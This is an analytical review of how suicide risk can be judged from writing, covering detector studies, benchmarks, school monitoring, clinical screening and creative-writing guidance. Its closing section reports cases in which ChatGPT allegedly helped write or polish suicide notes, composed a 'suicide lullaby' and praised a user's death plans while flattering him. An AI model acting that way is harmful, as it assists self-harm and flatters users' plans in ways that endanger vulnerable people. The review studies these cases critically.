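Published poems may be a poor place to look for acute risk, since poets write them over many years and revise them. Suicide notes are written much closer to the death. *Paradoxical positivity* (Leavitt, Hong and Walker, 2021) compared writings by 38 people who had died by suicide in two southern US cities with 38 blog posts about depression, 38 about suicidal thoughts and 38 about food, again by counting words.

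The notes contained fewer markers of distress than the blogs about depression and suicidal thoughts. They also contained more positive emotion than any of the blogs, including the ones about cooking. Leavitt and colleagues suggest that deciding to die may bring some relief from distress.

The difference may instead come from the intended reader. People writing farewell notes to their families say they love them, while people post in a depression forum to describe depression. With 38 texts in each group, the study can't separate these explanations. Which one is right may not matter much for an assistant, because a goodbye poem to named relatives has the same readers as a farewell note, and its mood could be just as misleading.

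Whether a text is meant as a goodbye to real people is a better clue to danger than its mood. A program that counts emotional words will miss such a goodbye, but a careful reader may notice it, particularly one who knows what the user said earlier.

People also hide suicidal thoughts when someone asks about them. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their final conversations. A reassuring poem or plain answer is therefore weak evidence of safety.

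### How datasets label jokes, quotations and metaphors

Most modern detectors learn from labelled examples, so how they treat a joke or a quoted lyric depends on the labels. One labelling method is to have experts read each post. *A Linguistic Analysis of Suicide-Related Twitter Posts* examined posts mentioning suicide that experts had graded from "strongly concerning" to "safe to ignore". A flippant remark or a song lyric would normally belong at the safe end. The strongly concerning posts contained more first-person pronouns, which fits Stirman and Pennebaker's result.

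The experts saw only the posts and didn't find out what happened to the people who wrote them. A program trained on their grades learns which posts worry an expert, which is useful. But if experts tend to dismiss quoted lyrics, the program will too, even when people quote a song because they can't find their own words. Moore and colleagues' rule that lyrics and metaphor don't count as suicidal intent would have the same effect on a detector trained with it.

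It takes less work to label posts by where they appeared. Song and colleagues trained their system on 231,998 Reddit posts, half from a forum called SuicideWatch, which were all labeled suicidal, and half from a forum for teenagers, which were all labeled safe. A message on SuicideWatch from someone worried about a friend would therefore be labeled suicidal, and a despairing poem on the teenagers' forum would be labeled safe. A program can score well on such data partly by learning how the two forums usually sound.

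### Testing for thoughts that nobody states

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSuiMind, a test built around people who are suicidal but never say so. The researchers started from a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate words such as "me" with words about life or death. People with suicidal tendencies link themselves more readily with death and less readily with life. The researchers turned these associations into patterns of writing and added habits of thought that often accompany depression, such as treating one failure as proof of being a failure.

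They then gave each text a source of stress, such as unemployment, bullying or bereavement, using Reddit posts to make the situations realistic. They replaced direct mentions of death with indirect images, such as staring at a blank screen, and had a language model write the text. Two annotators read each text and kept it only if both thought it expressed suicidal ideation, which left 1,308 texts.

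None of the texts in DeepSuiMind has a suicidal author, so the correct answers rest only on the recipe used to generate the texts and the agreement of two readers. The recipe is also broad. One of its patterns, reflection on other people's deaths "with subtle personal resonance", describes nearly every elegy, including the widower's. A model that learned to treat all such writing as suicidal would score well on DeepSuiMind but would mistake mourners for suicidal people.

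Li and colleagues gave the texts to eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4 graded the replies, counting one as suitable only if it did not make the person feel worse, offered more than general reassurance, and encouraged them to seek support from professionals or other people. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave suitable replies to 86% of the texts, GPT-4o-mini to 59% and Llama 3.1 70B to 36%. Replies to texts that didn't mention a specific situation, such as a lost job, scored lowest, and poems often don't mention one either.

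Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to detect implicit suicidal ideation. But they did not ask the models to detect it, and a model could have recognised the danger and still failed to suggest talking to someone. Song and colleagues did ask, using a version of DeepSuiMind with 1,605 texts. GPT-4o-mini classified between 94% and 98% of them as suicidal, depending on the instructions. For that model, at least, much of the problem seems to have been how it responded after recognising the danger.

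The instructions made a much bigger difference to GPT-5. It flagged 99% of the DeepSuiMind texts when told to be very sensitive to possible risk, 52% when told to weigh the evidence like a balanced expert, and 56% when told to be sceptical. But DeepSuiMind contains no safe texts, so a model that always answered "suicidal" would get a perfect score. The Reddit posts do include safe ones. Judging by the published scores, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about four in five of these with the sensitive instructions, and about one in seven with the balanced ones.

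Song and colleagues also tried to handle figurative language directly. In their system, a small, fast model classifies the short posts it can label with confidence, about two-thirds of the total. For the rest, one version of the system uses a language model to assess whether the person expresses intent, how distressed they are, whether they have a plan, whether the language is metaphorical and whether there are hints of farewell. The system converts these answers to numbers, and simpler programs combine them with the small model's output to classify the post.

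This version caught 98% of the suicidal Reddit posts and 99% of the DeepSuiMind texts, and judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the safe Reddit posts. These are good results for Reddit posts, but they may not carry over to poems, because the question about metaphor is designed for everyday exaggeration. The paper's example is a student who says an exam is killing them. The answer for a poem will nearly always be yes, so the question does little to distinguish one poem from another. A yes is also ambiguous, since people use metaphor both when they don't mean what they say and when they can't bring themselves to say it plainly. Elegies also contain hints of farewell, but usually to someone already dead.

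### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if few of the people it checks are in danger. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 conversations, catches 90% of those in which the user is at risk, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The share of its alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of users at risk.

| Base rate | At risk | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
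|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 150 | 135 | 15 | 4,993 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The detector's 90% and 5% are invented, and so are the base rates of 1% and 10%. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users. It is only a rough stand-in because it counts people instead of conversations and leaves out anyone in danger who gives no explicit sign.

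If *b* is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)). Odds may be easier to think about. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a user at risk as a user who is safe (90% versus 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 18. A flag raises the odds from about 1:666 to about 1:37 at a base rate of 0.15%, and from 1:9 to 2:1 at a base rate of 10%.

The detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 safe conversations if half its flags are to be right at the lowest base rate. At the highest base rate, about one in 87 of the conversations it doesn't flag would involve someone at risk, compared with one in 6,300 at the lowest.

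The base rate of danger that applies to a case depends mostly on facts outside the poem. If an assistant knows nothing about the novelist, it has no reason to think the novelist is at higher risk than the average user. The user in the fifth case has already said that they see no way forward, so they belong to a much smaller group in which danger is far more common. Someone who wrote the same goodbye poem after a week of planning a move abroad would belong to a third group. A past suicide attempt, a recent crisis or an answer to a direct question can also change which group a user belongs to.

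The base rate also depends on the kind of service. On Ash, the mental-health app, the six real cases among 600 random conversations imply a base rate of 1%. Nobody seems to have measured the rate among people who ask a general-purpose assistant for help with poems about death. It could well be higher than among people who ask for recipes, but it could still be low.

An assistant should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the detector flagged the fifth conversation because of the remark about seeing no way on, the assistant shouldn't also use that remark to raise the base rate it starts from before considering the flag.

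The detector's error rates can also differ between groups. A false-alarm rate of 5% across all conversations might be close to zero for requests about spreadsheets and very high for elegies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector wrongly flags half of all safe poems about death and catches 90% of those from people at risk. If 1% of poems about death came from people at risk, fewer than 2% of the flagged poems would. The flag would less than double the odds of danger, so the assistant would learn little from it beyond the fact that the poem was about death.

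### An audit of real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how detectors work in practice, drawn from 20,000 conversations on the app Ash. The app has two layers of protection. The model that talks to the user is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources. Separately, a classifier scans the user's messages for anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors the next few replies more closely.

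The researchers' AI judge flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The app's classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. In 77 of those 80, the conversational model had offered crisis resources without being prompted by the classifier. The other three involved self-injury but showed no sign of suicidal thoughts. In one of them, the only clue was the letters "SH" in the user's last message.

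If all 456 cases the classifier flagged were real, it missed 80 out of 536, or about 15%. The conversational model recognised the private self-harm code that the classifier missed, because the user had explained it earlier, and offered crisis resources.

The audit provides little evidence about false alarms because nobody checked how many of the 456 conversations really involved risk. Stamatis and colleagues say they measured only missed crises because these matter most clinically. They acknowledge that false alarms can do harm in clinical care, for example by putting someone in hospital unnecessarily, but they think the danger is much smaller with AI. The researchers' ties to the app's maker are a reason to want an independent audit, although they did publish the three failures.

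It is also unclear how far the results apply to creative requests. People open a mental-health app to talk about their feelings, and many will do so plainly. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant to fix the metre of a sonnet gives it much less information about how they feel.

### Software that scans pupils' writing

Many American schools have unintentionally been testing detectors on creative writing, because they monitor what pupils type on school laptops and accounts, including homework, diaries, poems and stories. One company, Gaggle, monitors about six million pupils, according to The Hechinger Report. Its software looks for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it could be serious.

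*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's reviewers screen the material before a school gets an alert, so the software alone presumably raises more false alarms.

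Some of the mistakes came from single phrases. Dunn (2026), in *School Surveillance of Student Speech*, describes a Lawrence student who had to explain the words "I wanted to kill", which she had written about a fly in an email to her grandmother. Gaggle's software flagged another student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

In Vancouver, Washington, reporters asked what set off alerts from the school district's monitoring software, and the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. According to The Hechinger Report, the software had flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threatened violence. Many of these alerts were serious, but many were not. In one false alarm, Bryn Foster, a student at the district's arts school, was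 called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

About a quarter of the pupils at the arts school had set off an alert, compared with about a tenth across the district. The alerts alone can't show whether the arts pupils were more troubled or just wrote more stories and poems.

Reading and research can also set off the software. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) mentions 26 alerts from one class's research and another over a play by Oscar Wilde. In Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety*, a counsellor recalls an alert about a girl who had only looked up song lyrics, but still thought the monitoring was important.

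Monitoring software has found some students at risk. In The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, says one program identified struggling pupils before their behaviour changed, including sociable ones who hid it well. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*, quoting a *New York Times* investigation, describes a girl in the same town who messaged a friend that she meant to kill herself. The software flagged the message, and police went to her home in the middle of the night. She had already begun an attempt and was rushed to hospital. Her message stated her intention plainly to a real person, and detectors handle that kind of text best.

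Counts of real crises are harder to interpret than counts of false alarms. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Somebody with the power to detain those pupils thought they were in danger, but that doesn't establish that all of them were. Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), the company based that number on reports from school districts, flagged content containing a clear suicide plan, or both. Many people who make a plan never act on it, so the figure can't be a count of deaths prevented.

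None of these sources reports how many pupils were in danger without setting off an alert. The Hechinger Report found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicides. Monitoring may also make pupils' writing less reliable evidence over time, because pupils who know about it change what they write. A counsellor in Vancouver said pupils find ways round the software, and a girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop.

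The *New York Times* investigation also describes a false alarm over a poem. Around midnight, three police officers came to a house in Connecticut because monitoring software had flagged a 17-year-old girl as at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents woke her and brought her downstairs. The officers asked her about the words and learned within a few minutes that they came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

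## How do clinicians and writing teachers find out whether a writer is at risk?

The police officers in Connecticut talked to the girl and learned within minutes what the monitoring software could not be used to determine from her poem. Clinicians also ask, because people often keep suicidal thoughts to themselves until somebody raises the subject, and fifty years of research have not produced a dependable way to infer who is in danger. Writing teachers ask too, though they usually start with the writing.

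*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* suggests that asking directly about suicide helps identify people at risk. It tested software that judged from people's written answers how much support they needed. A version that used only a few answers was accurate overall but tended to miss suicidal thoughts, and it did significantly better once the researchers added an explicit question about suicide. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the therapists who set the correct answers had just assessed each person for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A direct question is still useful, because neither a person nor software can find suicidal thoughts in an answer that leaves them out.

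### Why prediction fails

Franklin and colleagues' *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time to see what came before suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. The risk factors predicted each outcome only slightly better than chance, no type of factor was clearly better than the others, and predictions had not become more accurate in 50 years.

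The average study in Franklin and colleagues' analysis lasted nearly ten years, and few looked at several risk factors together. The analysis therefore can't show how well a clinician who knows a patient could judge the next few days. Franklin and colleagues recommended machine-learning algorithms, which can combine many factors. But a reader who infers danger from the despair in a poem is relying on one or two factors, much as the older studies did. Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues note in *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death* that many studies firmly link those two feelings to later suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while others find a much weaker link or none.

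Even stated suicidal thoughts predict suicide less well than one might expect. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when assessed earlier. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 78%. Some of these people were probably hiding their thoughts, but others may not have had any yet, because the deaths often came years after the assessment. Only about three in 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts outside psychiatric settings died by suicide during the studies. Having a plan was more strongly linked to later suicide than wishing to die, though only six of the 71 studies were relevant to that comparison.

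Clinicians' ratings of risk have a poor record too. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and four of those five were judged to be at low or no risk when the services last saw them. Clinicians therefore can't take a rating of "low risk" to mean that a patient is safe. The ratings may still have some value. If services put nine in ten of all their patients in those categories, the remaining tenth would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their suicide rate would be more than double that of the others.

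NICE, which advises England's health service on treatment, tells staff in its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) not to use scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. Staff also shouldn't use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. They should instead find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe. A mental health professional should explore why the person self-harmed on this occasion, what matters to them, what has happened in the past, what is coming up and what protects them. The guideline covers self-harm of any kind, whatever its purpose, so it would apply to the 16-year-old if the song is autobiographical.

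In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that NICE based these firm recommendations on very little evidence. They may be right that the ban is too sweeping, but the scales have not performed well enough so far to make a strong case for using them. One study listed in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* found that most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own estimates, and some did considerably worse.

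### The Columbia questions

Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) gives clinicians a widely used set of questions that run roughly from passive ideation to preparation. The version for family doctors has six questions. Doctors ask everyone questions 1, 2 and 6, and they ask questions 3, 4 and 5 if the answer to question 2 is yes.

| Question | What it asks about | What a yes leads to |
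|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up, in the past month | Referral to mental health care |
| 2 | Actual thoughts of killing oneself | Referral |
| 3 | Thinking about how one might do it | Referral |
| 4 | Having some intention of acting on the thoughts | Specialist consultation and safety precautions |
| 5 | Working out the details, and intending to carry them out | Specialist consultation and safety precautions |
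| 6 | Ever having done, started or prepared anything to end one's life | Referral, or consultation and precautions if it was in the past three months |

These questions would distinguish several cases that look alike on the page. Only the widower knows whether his line about following his wife means he would answer yes to question 1 alone or to question 2 as well. The woman in chemotherapy might answer yes to question 1 and no to question 2, and she would still be referred. The 16-year-old could truthfully answer no to all six, because question 6 concerns acts meant to end one's life, and cutting often has another purpose.

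The fifth case looks most serious on question 6, whose examples of preparation include writing a suicide note. If the goodbye poem is such a note, starting it would put the user in the most urgent group even if they answered no to every other question. In a card for the general public, Columbia University (2022) tells anyone who hears a yes to question 4, 5 or 6 to get help immediately and stay with the person.

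*Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the screen's questions on 18,684 patients at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week of their visit and 107 within a year. The best cut-off was a yes to question 3 or higher, which flagged about 56% of those who died within a week and about 24% of everyone else. Of the 3,776 patients recorded as reaching that level, seven died by suicide within a week and 37 within a year.

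The 56% is a rough figure because only 13 patients died in the first week. The researchers also had to estimate missing answers for a fifth of the patients. The hospital immediately admitted about half of the patients who scored above the cut-off, and if that care prevented some deaths, the questions would have looked less accurate than they were.

Columbia University sorts the answers into low, moderate and high risk, a practice NICE rejects. The disagreement matters more when someone answers no to every question than when they answer yes, because they may be hiding something or may feel differently tomorrow. Someone who says they intend to kill themselves needs help today, whatever proportion of such people die in the following year. NHS England accepts specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans as part of a wider conversation, but considers them insufficient on their own.

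An assistant doesn't decide who gets treatment, so some idea of how urgent the situation is helps it more than a risk category does. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside says in an interview that she thinks a chatbot should first work out whether someone is planning to act today or has suicidal thoughts that come and go.

### Can asking do harm?

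Some professionals avoid the question because they fear it could give a person the idea. *Practitioners' perspective* reports on staff who care for people with cancer. One staff member said they did not ask because they would blame themselves if the question triggered something. Another rejected this fear on a questionnaire and then admitted it in an interview. If her doctors and nurses feel the same way, the woman in chemotherapy could go through months of appointments without anyone asking her.

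*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) tested the fear that asking people about suicide can prompt suicidal thoughts. Researchers randomly assigned 443 patients with signs of depression, at four general practices, to answer questions about either suicidal thoughts or health and lifestyle. Those asked about suicide were no more likely to feel later that life was not worth living.

Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed the research and found no study in which asking had significantly increased suicidal thoughts. They suggested that talking about suicide might reduce such thoughts. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined results from 13 articles that tested whether asking causes harm, and found no significant harm.

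*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) also included studies that exposed people to other material about suicide. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, the paper found modest benefits, which were about twice as large in adolescents as in adults. A more recent study, described in National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, repeatedly screened children aged eight to 12 and found no sign of harm, whether or not the children had previously had suicidal thoughts.

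These results are reassuring, but they are averages. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, points out that nobody can rule out harm to a particular participant. The reviews probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Research participants have also agreed to take part, and usually have someone to turn to if a question upsets them. The three reviews appeared before today's chatbots, and people could react differently when a machine asks the question while they are working on a poem. Even so, fear of planting the idea is a poor reason for an assistant to stay silent when a user has given it grounds for concern.

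### Asking well, and planning for safety

How a clinician asks about suicide affects the answer. NHS England warns against leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invite a no. It recommends asking an open question, or saying that many people have thoughts of ending their lives and then asking whether this person has. It also tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value, since people may feel ashamed or afraid. If someone says there isn't much point any longer, the practitioner should try to find out what they mean, an approach that also works for a line of verse.

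When someone is at risk, the clinician and the person often write a safety plan together. NHS England gives the version by Stanley and Brown, which has six steps:

1. List the warning signs of a coming crisis, such as an anniversary.
2. List things the person can do alone that have helped before.
3. Name places, activities or company that would distract them.
4. Name friends or relatives they could ask for help, and agree it with them beforehand.
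5. Write down professionals and crisis lines, and what the person would need from them.
6. Make the surroundings safer.

People prepare a safety plan in advance because it is hard to think of what goes in it during a crisis. Whiteside compares the suicidal state to tunnel vision, in which people can barely recall how they got through earlier bad times. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* lists safety planning among measures that research has shown reduce risk. The plan depends on details that only the person can supply, so a general list of coping tips is a poor substitute.

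### The creative-writing classroom

A teacher who reads a desperate poem in coursework is in a different position from a clinician, because the student has asked for help only with the poem. The best-known guidance for this situation came out of the April 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, in which a student killed 32 people. Ed Falco, who had taught him playwriting, says in *Letter From Virginia Tech Gunman's Playwriting Professor to Students* that the English department had already reported the violence in the student's writing to university and police officials.

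Virginia Tech's *Responding to Disturbing Creative Writing* (August 2007) is mostly about threats to other people, but it also covers suicidal writing. It tells teachers that violent themes and gruesome details do not by themselves establish a problem, and advises them to compare the piece with the student's other work. A first violent story from someone who usually writes comedy might be an experiment. It also advises them to consider whether the violence has a purpose in the story, and whether the author or any character seems to reflect on it.

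If a teacher is still worried, and doesn't feel threatened, they talk to the student informally, perhaps after class. The teacher begins with the text, because that is more comfortable for the student. They might ask where the idea came from, why a character acts as he does, what effect an image should have, or which published authors influenced the piece. Then they mostly listen. If the student mentions a personal problem, or can't or won't discuss the piece as literature, the teacher suggests the counselling centre, offers to make the appointment and checks at a later class whether the student went. If the teacher is still concerned, they take the work to the director of creative writing, who can consult the student's other teachers. The department can then involve the university.

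The guide seems sensible, and the University of Oregon's *Disturbing Creative Writing* repeats most of it, but neither offers evidence that the method identifies the right students. The guide's test of whether a student can discuss the piece as literature can mislead, because a gifted student could discuss imagery fluently an hour before a suicide attempt, while a shy 16-year-old might only be able to say that the song "just came out". The way a student talks about a piece is a better reason to ask more questions than to stop asking. Virginia Tech itself says that behaviour can't be predicted from writing alone.

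Other universities vary the approach. East Carolina University's *Concerns About Content in a Student's Writing* (2020) gives teachers a list of questions and treats many yes answers as a reason to act. The list is quick to use, but it has the drawbacks of the checklists NHS England criticises. James Madison University (JMU) adds that disturbing work may be a student's attempt to communicate something personally important. A teacher who assumes that all such work is fiction would miss it.

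### Therapists and crisis lines

Poetry therapists, who use the reading and writing of poems in treatment, can respond to a poem without first deciding whether its speaker is the writer. They can discuss the poem for a while, asking what the body in the chemotherapy poem wants to be free of, and let the woman who wrote it say how much of that she feels herself. They can also ask her directly about suicide. British associations of art, drama and music therapists all endorse NHS England's guidance, so therapists who work through images aren't exempt from asking direct questions.

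Crisis-line workers usually don't know the person contacting them, and on a text line they don't hear a voice either, which makes them the closest human comparison to an AI assistant. They are trained to ask about suicide openly and early, and then about intent, preparation and what is keeping the person alive. Samaritans, the British charity that runs a crisis line, also endorses the NHS guidance. However, people who contact a crisis line expect to be asked about suicide, unlike a novelist who wants a better chapter ending. Crisis-line workers also have supervisors, and many crisis lines can contact the emergency services when a life is in immediate danger.

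### Signs beyond the page

Clinicians and writing teachers look for similar signs, few of which depend on how dark the writing is. One is a change from the writer's earlier work. If a widower has written wry, angry elegies for a year and now sends a calm one about giving away his wife's piano, the change is worth asking him about, even if the poem alone might not be. A lack of change can also be informative. For example, another death in a novelist's fourth crime novel is consistent with the earlier books.

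Real people and dates matter because they connect the writing to the writer's life. A poem to "my love" could be to anyone, but one that tells a living sister where to find the house keys gives her information she can use. NICE tells assessors to ask about specific upcoming events. An elegy that mentions a wedding anniversary may just be marking the occasion, but if the anniversary is on Friday, a careful reader would want to know how the widower expects to spend it. Preparation counts for more than names or dates, as in the Columbia questions. People often reveal it in passing, for example by mentioning that they are finding a home for the dog.

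Clinicians and teachers can also ask the writer about the work. If they ask the widower about the line on following his wife, he might explain that she always walked too fast and he spent 40 years catching up, which gives them a meaning that wasn't on the page. He might also go quiet, which is a reason to ask more, though neither response proves whether he is at risk.

Risk also depends on a writer's history. *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies that followed Chinese university students over time, found that previous suicidal thoughts roughly tripled the odds of later suicidal thoughts, and previous non-suicidal self-injury roughly doubled those odds. That is a good reason to ask the 16-year-old how things are now, even if the song is about last year.

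### What an assistant has to go on

In a text conversation, an assistant can't see that the widower is smiling or that the 16-year-old has been crying. It rarely has three years of someone's poems to compare with the latest one, and it can't show a worrying stanza to someone who taught the same student last term. The largest gap may be follow-up. The teacher can check next week whether the student went to counselling, and a clinician can revise a safety plan that isn't working. If the user in the fifth case closes the app, the assistant can't visit them and may never learn what happened.

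An AI assistant does have some advantages. A user may spend two hours on one elegy, explaining each image so the assistant can help, and few doctors have two hours to discuss a patient's poem. The assistant has every draft and remark from that conversation in the user's exact words, so it could compare the first version with the seventh. It can ask what a line means without seeming to change the subject, because an editor would ask that anyway.

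Users may also be more willing to answer a chatbot, since it can't admit anyone to hospital. Whiteside says many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being judged, treated differently or losing control over their choices, and NHS England says fear of hospital often keeps people silent. The 16-year-old might tell a chatbot something they would never tell a school counsellor who would have to ring their parents. The assistant would then have more information about the danger than anyone else, but would still need to persuade the 16-year-old to tell someone who could help in person.

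## What harm can come from simply helping with the writing?

In one well-documented case, ChatGPT seems to have helped a woman prepare for suicide by writing her farewell letter, or at least improving it. Two lawsuits describe other kinds of writing help before a death. Nobody has shown that the writing caused any of these three deaths, but the conversations suggest several ways it could have contributed. Research on suicide in news, films and songs indirectly supports some of these possibilities.

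### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She had been using ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry and told it about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that ChatGPT urged her to talk to a therapist and call the US crisis line. When she asked it to write her suicide note, it refused twice, but the third time it wrote the letter she left for her parents.

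This is better evidence than a court allegation because Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, gave NPR the conversations themselves. Accounts differ slightly on how much ChatGPT wrote. In an August 2025 essay for the *New York Times*, Reiley wrote that her daughter had asked the chatbot to improve her note, and in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* she describes it as help. Either way, Rottenberg had clearly asked for help with a suicide note and hadn't presented it as fiction.

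Reiley also wrote that the letter didn't sound like her daughter. The last words the family has from her are partly a chatbot's, which harms them even if the letter didn't influence her death.

Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but she thinks that without it her daughter would have confided more in other people and might still be alive. She has campaigned for regulation. Neither NPR nor RNZ mentions a lawsuit. OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that the company had kept working with mental health experts on ChatGPT's responses.

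### Austin Gordon

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died around 2 November 2025. His former partner, Megan Jones, told his story in 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. He started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and private jokes to share with her. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told ChatGPT he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was telling him it loved him too.

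Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that her complaint alleges ChatGPT turned *Goodnight Moon*, his favourite childhood picture book, into a "suicide lullaby" and described the end of existence as peaceful. Police found his body and a copy of the book beside him three days after that conversation ended. Gordon was in therapy and taking medication after the end of a long relationship, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. The complaint also alleges that he told ChatGPT he did not want to die. He had heard about Adam Raine's death and worried that the chatbot was manipulating him.

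The account of the lullaby comes from the complaint. Neither news report makes clear whether Gordon asked for it or ChatGPT suggested it. OpenAI called his death a very tragic situation and said it was reviewing the filings.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died at 16 on 11 April 2025. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that by that month ChatGPT was discussing the aesthetics of his plans with him. Five days before his death, he told it he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he did not owe them his survival, then offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. The complaint alleges only an offer, whereas NPR reports that Rottenberg received a finished letter.

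The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical information about suicide, so even if his parents win, the verdict may show little about how much the offer to help with a note mattered.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quotes selected parts of the chats. It has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account.

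The two accounts could both be true. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and also offer to draft a suicide note. The number of referrals would then be a poor measure of how safe it was.

### The state of the lawsuits

Both lawsuits are now part of one California proceeding. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a judge could take over. OpenAI supported the coordination, but Raine's father objected. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July, and that lawyers told the new judge the number could reach 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation could last for years.

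The proceeding was still growing in October 2026, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described four new private suits that the plaintiffs' side expected to join it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

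Gray is asking for damages and for changes to ChatGPT, including automatic refusals and an end to any conversation in which suicide comes up. Those rules would have prevented the lullaby, but they would also keep ChatGPT from helping with the novelist's chapter.

### What literary scholars found in the transcripts

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, read published chatbot conversations as literary critics would read a story. They focused on Raine and on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan whose parents are also suing OpenAI. They found a pattern they call "affirmative narration", in which the chatbot accepts whatever the user offers and builds on it, much as actors do in improvised theatre, but without the resistance that actors also give one another.

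When Raine described how he imagined his death, ChatGPT discussed the scene as the ending of a story and praised its coherence. It approved of the symbolism of a date he was considering. It praised the writing in Shamblin's goodbye note and later wrote a kind of eulogy for him while he was still alive. Roine and colleagues think these conversations drew on a familiar plot in which a lonely hero fights bravely and earns a beautiful death.

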